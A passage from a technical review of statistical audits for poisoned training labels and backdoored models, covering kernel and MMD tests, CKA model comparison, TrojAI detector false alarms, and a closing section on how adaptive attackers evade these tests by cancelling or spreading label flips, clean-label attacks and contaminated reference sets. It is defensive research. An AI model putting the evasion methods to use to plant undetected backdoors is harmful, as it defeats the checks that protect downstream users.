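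It is better to compare locally. The auditor computes the same kernel estimates at the same $x$ from trusted labels and takes the difference between the two disagreements. This difference would be close to zero for the unusual signs and about 0.6 for the poisoned pocket. However, the comparison requires trusted points within the short radius. An auditor with enough of them could compare the two short-radius estimates directly, 0.75 against roughly 0, which is the label-average test with a cell centred on $x$. Kernel disagreement is therefore most useful for choosing which inputs a person should look at first when trusted labels are too scarce for that test.

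*A Kernel Conditional Two-Sample Test* (Massiani, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published work to the local comparison. The test fits one function to each of two datasets with kernel ridge regression, which minimises squared error plus a penalty on functions that vary too sharply. It bounds, with high probability, how far each fitted function is from the true one at every input, and flags the inputs where the two fitted functions differ by more than these bounds allow. Most earlier tests of this kind report only that a difference exists somewhere.

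The guarantee holds for finite samples, even when later inputs depend on earlier results. But each label must be a fresh draw given its input, so the guarantee would not cover the repeated video frames that mislead the label-average test. It also requires a preset limit on how sharply the true functions can vary, because no useful test of this kind can detect every possible difference. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that the auditor can't know some of the quantities in the formula and that the resulting test is overly cautious. In practice they replace the margins with a resampling heuristic. Their examples are monitoring industrial processes and comparing dynamical systems, so nobody knows how well the method would find flipped labels.

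### How kernels respond to flipped labels

The most direct experiments on different kernels and flipped labels are old ones on support vector machines (SVMs). An SVM's output is a sum of labels weighted by similarity, $f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i y_i k(x,x_i)+b$, where the labels $y_i$ are −1 or 1 and the weights $\alpha_i$ and constant $b$ are set in training. In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2022), whose experiments date from the mid-2010s, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues attacked SVMs with either a linear kernel, which allows only straight boundaries, or a Gaussian kernel, whose similarity falls off with distance and which allows curved ones.

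On one artificial dataset, a parabola separated the classes. The strongest attack flipped 20 of the 200 training labels and raised the Gaussian SVM's test error from 2.5% to 21.75%. The linear SVM already had a high error on the clean data, because a straight line can't match a parabola, and the flips could add little to it. The two kernels must therefore have disagreed on many inputs before the attack. By causing errors in the Gaussian SVM, the flips could have reduced that disagreement at some inputs.

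The results on five real datasets are less encouraging for a detector. With 20% of the labels flipped, the optimised attacks raised the error close to 50%, and they usually did similar damage with both kernels. The exception was flipping the labels farthest from the boundary, which worked fairly well against linear SVMs but hardly affected Gaussian ones. The kernel check relies on differences like this. However, Xiao and colleagues measured the average error over a test set and, in most of their attacks, chose the flips to suit the SVM under attack, so the results don't show how far two kernels would disagree at a given input after the same flips.

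*LMD3* (2024) offers some support for using narrow bandwidths. It planted paraphrases of test questions in a language model's training data and estimated how densely the training text clustered around each question. Questions with planted paraphrases stood out at narrow bandwidths, but less so as the bandwidth grew. This result concerns the number of similar texts, not their labels.

In *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2020) use a kernel as part of a defence for an SVM. They estimate the local dimension of the data around each training point from kernel-derived distances, and the SVM gives less weight to points whose estimate is more typical of attacked data than of honest data. They report that this reduced error rates by 10% on average. The method uses a single kernel, so it does not measure disagreement between kernels.

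### What filters based on agreement would miss

An older method flags a label when several classifiers contradict it. Brodley and Friedl (2011) did this with a set of learning algorithms in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, first published in 1999. A consensus filter removes an example only if all the classifiers contradict its label, and a majority filter removes it if most do. On five datasets, filtering improved accuracy with up to 30% of the labels wrong. The consensus filter discarded less good data than the majority filter but left more bad data in place.

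An auditor could treat the kernels as the classifiers in a consensus filter, but the filter would fail in the two-radius example. For an altered input at $x$, the short kernel's estimate of 0.75 supports the false label of 1 and only the long kernel contradicts it, so the filter would keep the label. The auditor could instead detect the pocket from the disagreement between the kernels.

In *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd (2026) measured neighbour disagreement on 870,514 apps, using 5 neighbours by default and 50 in one of their stricter settings. They combined the result with two other detectors, but did not look for apps on which the two neighbourhood sizes disagreed. Their labels record only whether an app had disappeared from the store, so an app that its developer withdrew has the same label as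 one that Google banned.

At the default settings, all three detectors flagged 7,598 apps. Removing the flagged apps did not improve the prediction model. A model trained only on apps from this group had an AUROC of 0.25 on the test data, so it tended to rank the apps in reverse order. This is partly because two of the detectors select apps whose labels contradict their neighbours or a classifier's prediction. There was some independent support for the flags. Among removed apps whose label two malware scanners confirmed, flagged apps appeared at as little as 0.43 times the expected rate. But Dobles Montalvan and colleagues had no record of the true reasons, so they could call the flagged apps only candidates for wrong labels.

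### Why tests combine several bandwidths

An auditor who doesn't know the size of the pocket doesn't know which bandwidth to use. Statisticians have the same problem with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a way of using a kernel to tell whether two samples come from the same distribution. For a kernel $\kappa$,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\left[\kappa(x,x') + \kappa(y,y') - 2\kappa(x,y)\right],$$

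where $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from one distribution and $y$ and $y'$ are independent draws from the other. Suppose two clean images have an average similarity of 0.6, two suspect images 0.7, and a clean and a suspect image 0.5. Then $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is $0.6+0.7-1.0$, or 0.3. If both samples came from the same distribution, the three averages would be equal and the result would be zero.

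When the kernel is a partition, the formula becomes $\sum_k (p_k-q_k)^2$, where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of the two samples that fall in cell $k$. If two points must also have the same label to count as similar, the sum runs over every combination of cell and label. MMD can therefore compare labelled datasets as well as unlabelled ones.

To decide whether a value is unusually large, the auditor pools the two samples, splits the pool at random many times and recomputes the statistic for each split. A 5% test flags the suspect sample if its value exceeds 95% of the recomputed values. Like the label-average test, this permutation test gives false alarms if the honest inputs differ between the samples. In the earlier example of a cell with too many night photographs, suppose 220 of 400 suspect photographs and 100 of 400 reference photographs were taken at night. A random split puts about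 160 night photographs in each half, so the actual split looks unusual even if every label is honest.

*Measuring Differences between Conditional Distributions using Kernel Embeddings* (2026) gives an algorithm for this case. It assigns each photograph to the suspect half with a probability that depends on the photograph, and keeps the size of each half fixed. In the example, the random splits would keep about 220 night photographs in the suspect half and 100 in the other, and any remaining difference would point to the labels. The auditor has to know or estimate those probabilities.

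A kernel with a very small bandwidth gives almost every pair a similarity near 0, and one with a very large bandwidth gives almost every pair a similarity near 1. In both cases MMD is close to zero whatever the data. The best bandwidth lies between these extremes and depends on a difference the auditor hasn't seen yet. Trying many bandwidths and reporting the most striking result would raise the false positive rate, so aggregated tests combine the results of several kernels into one statistic and apply the permutation test to it.

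Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, used adversarial images to compare how well such tests detect that a batch of incoming images differs from a clean set. They did not test for altered labels or backdoors, and they note that harmless changes in the incoming images can also raise an alarm. The table gives the share of adversarial batches that each test flagged on CIFAR-10 at a 5% false positive rate per batch.

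| Test | 10 images | 20 images | 30 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD (one kernel) | 29.2% | 48.6% | 65.0% | 83.2% |
| MMDAgg (several) | 34.2% | 47.6% | 63.2% | 91.2% |
| MMD-FUSE (several) | 52.4% | 89.2% | 99.4% | 100% |
| MMD-DUAL (several) | 75.2% | 97.8% | 100% | 100% |

Two of the three aggregated tests were clearly better than the single kernel, but the third, MMDAgg, was no better with 20 or 30 images. The ranking of MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE is uncertain, because in another experiment with batches of 50 adversarial images, Zhou and colleagues report 100% for MMDAgg and 90.8% for MMD-FUSE, almost the reverse of the figures in the table.

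A better statistic helped more than extra kernels did. Adversarial images change the spread of the features more than their average, and MMD mainly measures the average. A test that compared only the spread, with one kernel, flagged every batch of ten images. When 80% of the images in a batch of 50 were clean, this test still flagged 77.8% of batches, while none of the aggregated MMD tests flagged more than 9.6%. USAD, which combines the spread with another statistic, flagged 35.0%, so adding a weak measure to a useful one can evidently reduce detection substantially. This suggests that the kernel check should use a few bandwidths chosen to match plausible pocket sizes, rather than dozens.

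### Comparing the models of two providers

The comparison of kernels has a counterpart for finished models. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Lie Detector*, consider a customer who orders the same model from two independent providers and looks for differences between them. Their measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). The customer runs the same $n$ inputs through both models and records the activations of one layer in matrices $A_1$ and $A_2$, with a row for each input. From each matrix they build a table of the similarities between all pairs of inputs, $K_j = H A_j A_j^{\top} H$, where multiplying by $H$ subtracts the averages. Then

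$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_1K_2)}{\sqrt{\|K_1\|_F^2\,\|K_2\|_F^2}}.$$

The numerator multiplies corresponding entries of the two tables and adds the results. The denominator scales the total so that two tables with the same pattern give 1. Rotating or uniformly rescaling a model's features doesn't change the result, and the layers can have different sizes, so the customer can compare models with different architectures. If the inputs include stop signs with a yellow square, a model without the backdoor places them near the other stop signs, while a backdoored model places them near the speed-limit signs, so the two tables differ.

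The customer doesn't know the trigger and has to search for it. Using about 1,000 clean samples, Lie Detector adjusts a small pattern and its position until adding it makes the two models' tables as different as possible and pushes the outputs towards one answer. This search can also find patterns that make a model without a backdoor misclassify inputs. Lie Detector therefore trains both models a little further on 10% of the clean data, which tends to weaken a backdoor. It flags a model if the pattern's success rate falls by more than 20 percentage points.

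Wang and colleagues tested 20 clean and 20 backdoored image classifiers per attack. Across three attacks and two datasets, they report detection rates of 97.5% to 100% and false positive rates of 0% to 5% per clean model. Since 97.5% of 20 is 19.5 models, that rate must be an average over repeated runs or be defined in some other way. They also tested ten clean and ten backdoored models that combine images and text per attack, and report detection rates of 90% to 100% and false positive rates of 0% to 10%.

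The extra training step is the main reason for the low false positive rate. In one comparison, Lie Detector wrongly flagged 10% to 30% of clean models without the step and none with it. In the deepest of four groups of layers in an image classifier, CKA was 0.872 for clean models and 0.427 for backdoored ones. In the shallowest group the values were 0.974 and 0.945, so a customer who looked only there would see almost no difference. Detection rates across six architectures ranged from 80% to 100%, although Wang and colleagues also describe detection as 100% for all six.

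These results assume that the providers, who may plant a backdoor, don't know how the test works and don't interfere with it. The providers must also be independent. If both trained on the same poisoned data, their models could learn the same backdoor and represent triggered images in the same way, and CKA could stay high. The method also assumes that the customer supplies clean data, so it doesn't cover poison that was already in the dataset. But the customer pays for only two models and needs no clean reference models, while the mystery shopper has to train a pool of them.

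CKA compares two models over a whole set of inputs, using the same kind of kernel for both, and gives one number for the pair. The kernel-disagreement check compares different kernels on one set of labels and gives a number for each input.

### Voting among models trained on separate data

Levine and Feizi's defence also compares models, but for a different purpose. It trains a separate classifier on each part of a partition of the training data, and the classifiers vote on each input. The winning margin determines how many altered labels the vote is guaranteed to withstand. Suppose ten classifiers vote on a photograph, eight for "stop" and two for "speed limit", and ties go to "stop". An attacker has to change four votes to make "speed limit" win. Each altered label can affect only one classifier, so three altered labels can't change the answer. In general, the guaranteed number is half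 the winning margin, rounded down, with an adjustment for ties.

This calculation assumes the worst case, in which a single flip is always enough to change a classifier's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* instead calculates how many flips each classifier can withstand. If every classifier in the example needed at least 20 flips to change its vote, the attacker would need at least 80, and the guarantee would rise from three flips to 79. Its calculation is exact for infinitely wide neural networks, because these behave like a kernel method with one particular kernel. Networks of ordinary width need looser bounds.

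The new calculation changes how finely one should divide the data. Under the worst-case assumption, more parts mean more votes and a larger possible margin, but each classifier learns from less data. On CIFAR-10, ten parts with the new calculation gave a median guarantee up to 26.5% larger than a thousand parts with the old calculation.

The guarantee also applies to data that an attacker has already altered. If the vote on the suspect data can withstand 79 flips and the attacker made no more than 79, the answer is the same as it would have been with clean data. But the user has to assume a limit on the number of flips, because they can't tell from the vote how many there were. For example, an eight-to-two vote can result from a few poisoned parts or from a blurred photograph.

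A detector could look for inputs on which the voting classifiers disagree unusually often, much as the kernel check looks for a spread between estimates. The certification study does not test this, and an attack spread evenly over the parts would probably evade such a detector. If 1,500 flips fall evenly over ten parts, each classifier trains on 150 of them, and all ten might learn the same backdoor and vote for the attacker's label.

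## False alarms on honest data and models

Both checks flag data that differ from what the auditor expected, which can happen without tampering. Annotators make mistakes, the mix of inputs changes, and some honest examples don't follow the general pattern. Tests of finished models can also flag a class as the target of a backdoor when it just has very strong features.

### Ordinary labelling mistakes

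*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) distinguishes poisoning, in which an attacker with a limited budget chooses which examples to alter, from noise, which arises while the data are being generated and affects examples by chance.

The label-average test assumes that the suspect and reference labels have the same error rate, which is often false because people tend to label a reference set more carefully. If annotators get a share $\eta$ of binary labels wrong at random, a cell's average moves from $m$ to $m + \eta(1-2m)$. An error rate of 7.5% therefore raises a cell's average from 0.10 to 0.16, the same shift the attacker produced with 24 flips in the 20-cell example. It would also lower an average of 0.90 to 0.84 and leave an average of 0.50 unchanged. If every cell's average has drifted towards one half, noise is the likely cause. A shift in a single cell is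 harder to interpret, since honest mistakes can also be concentrated, for instance in night photographs that annotators found hard to read.

The most direct check is to have people inspect labels from the flagged cell. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, tested such inspection with 48 experts from three labelling companies. Each expert judged 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, 10% of them poisoned. The experts caught 91.67% of the poisoned examples when the attacker had changed only labels, but they also rejected 9.13% of clean examples. The auditor should therefore also give the inspectors examples from an unflagged cell, to measure how often they reject good labels.

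Inspectors should also start by checking the label that is too common. The attacked cell has 64 labels of 1, and 24 of them are false. At the error rates that Zeng and colleagues found, inspectors would reject about 26 of the 64, compared with six if all were correct. In a random sample of 64 labels from the whole cell, they would reject about nine, which is too close to six to show whether the cell was attacked.

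Relabelling can show that labels are wrong but not that anyone altered them deliberately. With 7.5% noise, 27 of the 64 labels would be false, and the inspectors would see much the same thing as after the attack. The auditor would then have to check the other cells and find out whether the wrong labels came from one annotator or supplier. Relabelling also does little to detect clean-label attacks. When the attacker had changed only the images, the experts missed more than 86% of the poisoned images, compared with about 90% for random guessing.

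### A change in the inputs

A change in the mix of inputs breaks the label-average test's assumption of a common population, as the extra night photographs did when they raised a cell's average from 0.10 to 0.16. An auditor who suspects this can split the cell and compare the parts:

| | Reference photographs | Labels of 1 | Suspect photographs | Labels of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 300 | 15 (5%) | 180 | 9 (5%) |
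| Night | 100 | 25 (25%) | 220 | 55 (25%) |

Splitting the cell on the relevant variable makes the gap disappear, whereas flipped labels would still leave a gap in at least one of the parts. Relabelling would also clear the cell, because its labels are right. Splitting works only if the auditor thinks of the variable and someone has recorded it.

An auditor with no reference set might look for a class with too many examples. This can work on CIFAR-10, whose classes are all the same size. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) rejects the idea because the label counts in its training data were highly uneven before any poisoning.

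Changed inputs can also make a threshold unreliable. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tests a detector of adversarial images, so its results apply to poisoning only by analogy. The test added random noise to honest images and kept those whose predicted class stayed the same. A threshold meant to flag 5% of honest images flagged 4.77% and 4.46% at the two lower noise levels, but 17.51% at the highest. At that highest level, a threshold meant to flag 1% flagged 12.38%, exceeding its intended rate by a much larger factor.

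### Rare subgroups

Small groups of unusual but correctly labelled examples, such as the 12 odd speed-limit signs, violate the kernel check's assumption that label probabilities change slowly. Inspectors can clear such a group by confirming its labels. If the check trains a network, the auditor can also repeat it with another random seed, since Tamang's clustering raised false alarms in only two of five runs on clean CIFAR-10 data.

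Subgroups cause similar false alarms in an audit of a classifier's answers. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, give an example from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors. They trained an honest classifier to recognise about 60 types of place, such as airports and hospitals, in satellite images. For each type, they compared the classifier's error rates inside and outside ranges of longitude, month, time of day and cloud cover. They used the same pooled $z$ as the label-average test, but averaged errors instead of labels.

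For military facilities, $z$ was −14.3 for images taken between 8:00 and 9:00, compared with the rest of the day, and −15.5 for a band of longitude where the classifier made fewer errors than elsewhere. Picking the most extreme of many ranges exaggerates both figures. However, Reese and colleagues tried at most about 2,000 ranges per type of place, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them would raise the threshold only to about 5. Nobody had tampered with the classifier, but the differences are real unless the images are far from independent.

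An auditor who finds such a subgroup can train another classifier on trusted data of the same kind. If the new classifier has the same weakness, the cause is probably the data or the task. Reese and colleagues propose future work to test whether models with larger subgroup differences also trigger more false alarms in backdoor detectors.

### Triggers that nobody planted

A small pattern can move inputs into one class even in a model that nobody has tampered with. Many detectors search a finished model for such a pattern and assume that it exists only if someone planted it, so they can raise false alarms on honest models. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) pasted a 25×25-pixel patch resembling a junco's eyes and beak onto hummingbird pictures, and an ordinary model that can tell the two birds apart classified 78% of the pictures as juncos.

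Such natural triggers can be as effective as planted ones. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found a patch that made an ordinary model assign 93.82% of 50,000 test photographs to one class. That is slightly higher than the yellow square's rate on stop signs, so a high success rate doesn't prove that a model is compromised.

Natural triggers caused many false alarms in the second round of TrojAI's detection competition, where the models classified artificial traffic signs. In one clean model, two classes were both blue octagons and differed only in a small symbol at the centre, so copying the symbol from one to the other changed the predicted class. The number of false alarms also depends on the size of pattern that a detector searches for. Planted polygons in that round covered 85 to 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues let a scanner called ABS use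 patterns of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

EX-RAY checks whether a pattern consists of the features that normally separate the two classes. It first finds a small set of internal units for which swapping the values between images of the two classes also swaps the model's answers. It then finds the units that separate images with the pattern from the same images without it. If the two sets overlap heavily, EX-RAY treats the pattern as natural.

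With a smaller size limit, ABS alone flagged 254 of 276 models with planted polygons (92%) and 218 of 552 clean models (39%). Adding EX-RAY reduced these to 198 (72%) and 19 (3%). In one of the models that EX-RAY wrongly cleared, the attacker had planted a red polygon, and the two classes happened to differ in whether their signs had red or white borders. EX-RAY also wrongly flagged a clean model with two classes so similar that almost any small change could turn one into the other.

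### Clean models that most detectors got wrong

Reese and colleagues took the best detector from each competing team and counted a clean model as a "natural vulnerability candidate" if at least half of these detectors misjudged it. The table gives the results for the test models in each round.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
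| Clean models | 50 | 72 | 144 | 144 | 252 | 240 | 192 | 180 | 216 | 72 | 108 | 60 |
| Candidates | 7 | 2 | 11 | 6 | 36 | 16 | 8 | 7 | 22 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Share | 14% | 3% | 8% | 4% | 14% | 7% | 4% | 4% | 10% | 11% | 1% | 3% |

Over all twelve rounds, 126 of 1,730 clean models (about 7%) were candidates. The low share in round 2 is consistent with the many false alarms from ABS, because the table counts only failures shared by the teams' best entries. ABS is a single scanner, and it was tested on the training models with settings that produced many alarms.

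In several rounds, the candidates had undergone stronger adversarial training than other clean models, even though, according to Liu and colleagues, the organisers had introduced adversarial training in round 3 to suppress natural triggers. The training data may matter too. Half of the candidates in round 5 were trained on Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets. Neither pattern held in every round, and many models with the same settings were not among the candidates, so Reese and colleagues don't claim to have found the cause.

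The definition also establishes only that detectors misjudged these models, not that the models contain natural triggers. Reese and colleagues searched for natural triggers in round 11 by optimising patches on traffic signs. In some poisoned models, the search rediscovered the planted trigger. With those cases removed, the patches worked about equally well on clean and poisoned models, but less reliably than planted triggers, which almost always worked. They conclude that natural weaknesses did not appear to distort the programme's results. However, round 11 had only one candidate, so this doesn't explain the 36 candidates in round 5.

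### Removing a class's own features from the score

Changing the detector's score can also reduce false alarms. Many detectors compute a score for each class and flag a model if one class stands out. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* points out that every class's own features contribute to its score, but the trigger contributes only to the target class's score. Its method, CSO, therefore suppresses each class's own features during the search.

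Suppose a detector scores each class of a linear classifier by the largest output that any input of length 1 can produce, which equals the length of the class's weight vector. An honest class with strong features scores 10. The weight vector of a backdoor's target class has a component of length 8 from the class's own features and a perpendicular component of length 6 from the trigger, so that class also scores $\sqrt{8^2+6^2}=10$. If the detector searches only inputs perpendicular to each class's own features, the honest class scores 0 and the target class scores 6.

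Real networks don't separate features so neatly. CSO uses a few clean images to learn which internal features matter to a class, then penalises the detector's search when it uses similar features. The table gives the false positive rate with and without CSO for three detectors. MMBD searches for an input that maximises the gap between one class's score and the others, Neural Cleanse searches for a small patch, and PT-RED searches for a slight change to the image.

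| Detector | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs | TinyImageNet (40 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBD | 14% | 24% | 22% |
| MMBD with CSO | 4% | 14% | 12% |
| Neural Cleanse | 28% | 38% | 90% |
| Neural Cleanse with CSO | 30% | 26% | 72% |
| PT-RED | 38% | 58% | 0% |
| PT-RED with CSO | 28% | 34% | 0% |

Unlike EX-RAY, CSO usually improved detection as well. When a patch attack on one CIFAR-10 class poisoned 0.1% of the training set, MMBD detected the backdoor and identified its target in 66% of runs without CSO and 96% with it.

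These rates come from ten clean models per dataset, each tested with five random seeds. On CIFAR-10, the drop from 14% to 4% means two false alarms in 50 runs instead of seven, and both remaining ones could come from a single model. False alarms also fell with more clean images. MMBD with CSO wrongly flagged 30% of runs with one image per class, 8% with five and 4% with ten. With ten images per class, detection of the patch attack fell only from 96% to 90% when 30% of the images had wrong labels, but the effect on false alarms was not reported for that experiment.

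### How many flagged models are compromised

Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if few models are compromised. Suppose 100 of 10,000 models are compromised, and a test flags 90% of those and 5% of the honest models. It flags 90 compromised models and 495 honest ones, so only about 15% of the flagged models are compromised.

The auditor can then run a second test, with the same error rates, on the 585 flagged models. If its errors are independent of the first test's, it flags 81 of the compromised models and about 25 of the honest ones, so about 77% of the models that fail both tests are compromised. But the auditor now misses 19 compromised models instead of 10.

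Two tests on the same data or model rarely make independent mistakes. If the reference set contains 30 labels of 1 in a cell where 40 would be typical, every test that uses those labels will find too many 1s in the suspect data. Fresh reference labels would solve that problem, but repeating a trigger search doesn't remove a natural trigger from the model. Suppose the second test flags half of the honest models that failed the first, instead of 5%. About 248 honest models then fail both tests, and only 25% of all models that fail both are compromised.

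The TrojAI results suggest that detectors share mistakes. If four detectors each flagged 5% of clean models independently, two or more would flag a given clean model only 1.4% of the time. The actual rate was higher in most rounds, although the real detectors may also have had false positive rates above 5%.

Combining different detectors can still help. In round 3, Reese and colleagues trained a program to combine the outputs of 17 detectors from three teams. They scored it by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes and is 0.69 for a detector that always outputs 50%. The combination scored 0.148, clearly better than combinations of detectors from a single team. A combination of just five detectors, with at least one from each team, did almost as well, scoring 0.149.

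## How an attacker can escape the tests

An adaptive attacker knows how a test works and plans the tampering around it. Most of the detection rates given so far were measured against attackers who ignored the test. When one attacker chose label flips to avoid the prototype check, filters caught fewer than half of them. The label-average test assumes that the attacker changes labels, mostly in one direction and in a few cells, and leaves the reference set alone. An attacker can violate any of these assumptions, and every response available to the auditor has a drawback. Figures without a named source are calculations.

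### Changes that cancel within a cell

Suppose a cell has 400 labels with an average of 0.10, so 40 of them are 1. The attacker changes 16 zeros to ones and 16 ones to zeros. The average is still 0.10 and $z$ is 0, although 8% of the labels are now wrong.

The auditor can respond by splitting the cell. Suppose it holds 200 day and 200 night photographs, both groups have an honest average label of 0.10, and the attacker raised labels only in the day group and lowered them only in the night group. The two averages are then 0.18 and 0.02. The standard error for 200 labels is $\sqrt{0.10\times0.90/200}=0.021$, so each average is about 3.8 standard errors from 0.10. Splitting all 20 cells of the earlier example makes 40 tests and raises the threshold to 3.23, which both halves exceed. But this assumes the auditor knows the clean expectation. If the auditor has to estimate it from 200 reference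 labels in each half, the scores fall to about 2.7 and the test misses the attack. Comparing the halves with each other gives a $z$ of 5.3 without any reference labels, but honest labels often have different averages for day and night photographs too.

The split also has to separate the two kinds of change. If the auditor divides the cell at random, each half gets about eight changes in each direction. The net change in a half is then typically about three labels, which is less than the usual variation of about four labels in an honest count.

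Cancelling also has drawbacks for the attacker. Every useful flip needs another in the opposite direction, and this cell has only 40 ones available to flip. After the attack, 16 of the cell's 40 labels of 1 are false. At the error rates that Zeng and colleagues measured, human inspectors would reject about 17 of the 40, compared with about four if all the labels were correct. But the test has flagged nothing, so the inspectors would have to check the rarer label in every cell, which would mean about 800 labels if all 20 cells were like this one.

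### Changes spread over many cells

An attacker can also make a few changes in each of many cells. Arias-Castro and colleagues give the limit of what any test can then detect. Suppose the attacker moves $p^{1-\alpha}$ of $p$ cell averages by $A=\sqrt{2r\log p}$ standard errors each. As $p$ grows, no test does better than a coin toss if $r$ is below

$$\rho^*(\alpha)=\begin{cases}\alpha-\tfrac12, & \tfrac12<\alpha<\tfrac34,\\[2pt] \left(1-\sqrt{1-\alpha}\right)^2, & \tfrac34\le\alpha<1.\end{cases}$$

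With 10,000 cells of 400 labels each and a known average of 0.10 in every cell, one standard error is six labels per cell. An attacker can hide about 26 flips if they use only one cell, or about ten in each of 25 cells ($\alpha\approx0.65$), for a total of 250. These numbers are rough because the formula holds in the limit of very many cells. The overall average also limits the attacker. Its standard error over all four million labels is 600 labels, so 250 flips in one direction would be too few to detect, but 2,400 would be detectable.

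The auditor doesn't need to know how widely the attacker spread the changes. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* shows that higher criticism succeeds over the same range of sparsity and strength as the likelihood ratio test, which requires knowing both. No choice of statistic can detect changes below the limit, so to find them the auditor has to merge cells that the attacker treated alike. If the 25 attacked cells all contain trucks and the auditor pools them, the 250 flips fall among 10,000 labels and $z$ is about 8. But the auditor has to guess the right grouping, and each additional grouping adds a test and raises the threshold.

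Spreading poisoned examples across the partition's cells probably weakens a backdoor only slightly, because the trigger links examples from different cells. It does more to weaken an attack meant to cause errors on ordinary inputs of one kind, since ten false labels among 400 neighbours have little influence.

### Attacks that leave the labels correct

A clean-label attack changes the cell label averages only if the auditor's encoder places the altered images in the wrong cell. Suppose it places 12 altered speed-limit signs in a cell with 400 other images, 2% of which are speed-limit signs. The share of "speed limit" labels in that cell rises to 4.9%, and $z$ is about 4.1. A good frozen encoder is the best protection against label flipping, but it would probably place the 12 signs with other speed-limit signs. The test would then miss the attack, however much data the auditor had.

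The auditor can compare the inputs instead, for example with an MMD test between suspect and trusted images that share a label. Testing one class at a time helps because the poisoned images may be concentrated in a single class. Zeng and colleagues cite a clean-label backdoor that needed to poison only 0.05% of TinyImageNet. Those images all belong to the target class, so with 200 classes of equal size they make up 10% of it.

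The tests may miss an attack even when it alters 10% of the inputs. In the experiments with adversarial images, the aggregated MMD tests flagged fewer than a tenth of the batches in which a fifth of the images were altered. Legitimate changes, such as a new camera, also raise alarms. An attacker can also target the test itself. *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2022) finds that imperceptible changes to the data can mislead tests of this kind, even several at once, and proposes training the kernel on such manipulated samples as a defense.

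### A contaminated or known reference set

Many defences depend heavily on a clean reference set. Zeng and colleagues put poisoned examples into the reference sets of five such defences. With one poisoned image among 100, the share of poison that a frequency-based detector found fell from 99.95% to 3.11%. Ten poisoned examples among 1,000 lowered the AUROC of MNTD, which tests whole models, from 0.999 to 0.628.

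The label-average test should fail more gradually, because one wrong label among 100 moves the reference average by only one percentage point. However, the attacker needs to alter fewer labels when the reference set is small. To hide the 24 flips in the earlier example, the attacker has to alter 24 reference labels if the auditor has 400 in that cell, but only six if the auditor has 100.

An auditor can build a tolerance for corruption into the test. Schrab and Kim (2025), in *Robust Kernel Hypothesis Testing under Data Corruption*, start from a permutation test and let the user choose $r$, the largest number of corrupted samples to allow for. (This $r$ has nothing to do with the one in the formula above.) The test rejects only if

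$$T_0 > q + 2r\Delta_T,$$

where $T_0$ is the statistic on the actual data, $q$ is the usual threshold from the permuted data, and $\Delta_T$ is the most that one sample can change the statistic. The factor of 2 is there because corruption can raise $T_0$ and lower $q$ at the same time. With this margin, the false positive rate per dataset stays at its intended level whichever $r$ samples the attacker alters.

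The margin for corrupted labels raises the threshold considerably in a small cell. Suppose a cell has 400 suspect and 400 reference labels, an expected average of 0.10, and an allowance of eight corrupted labels in each set. One label moves an average by 0.25 percentage points, so the threshold for the gap rises by four points, from about 6.4 to 10.4. The attacker can then flip about 42 suspect labels before reaching it, instead of 26, or about 50 if the attacker has also altered eight reference labels to narrow the gap.

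Tolerating altered samples makes a test less sensitive, but the loss is smaller in large samples. Schrab and Kim show that for MMD, tolerating up to about $\sqrt{n}$ altered samples, or 100 out of 10,000, does not change how the smallest detectable difference shrinks as $n$ grows. When the number tolerated, $r$, is larger than that, the test misses differences smaller than about $r/n$, and they prove that no other test can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The tolerance covers the suspect data as well as the reference data, so the test treats a poisoning attack that alters no more than $r$ samples as acceptable.

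Without such a margin, a kernel test can flag contamination that the auditor would rather ignore. Liu and Briol (2024) show that existing kernel tests of whether data fit a model are not robust to mild perturbations.

If the auditor has no trusted data, Zeng and colleagues' META-SIFT tries to extract a clean subset from the suspect data. Because poisoned examples follow a different distribution from clean ones, it looks for a split where a model trained on one part does badly on the other. They report that every example it selected was clean under a wide range of attacks. Some existing methods did worse than random selection. In the class affected by a label-flipping attack, 83.3% of randomly chosen examples were clean, compared with 69.0% of those chosen by a method based on training losses.

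META-SIFT assumes that most of the data are clean, and it selects the same number of examples from every class. An auditor who used its output to estimate the label averages expected from clean data would therefore have to reweight the classes to their true shares. The selected subset probably also contains too few borderline images, which would distort the averages in mixed cells. Zeng and colleagues did not use META-SIFT for this purpose.

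A clean reference set can still fail if the attacker has seen it. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found that manipulated training data can pass standard statistical tests that compare them with the audit data, such as Welch's $t$-test for a difference in means. They recommend drawing fresh audit data independent of the model and its training data. The label-average test would then need new trusted labels for every audit.

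### Tests with a secret key

The auditor can also keep part of the test secret. *Keyed Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests Protecting Machine Learning From Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Chu and colleagues, 2020) borrows this idea from cryptography, where the method is public and only the key is secret.

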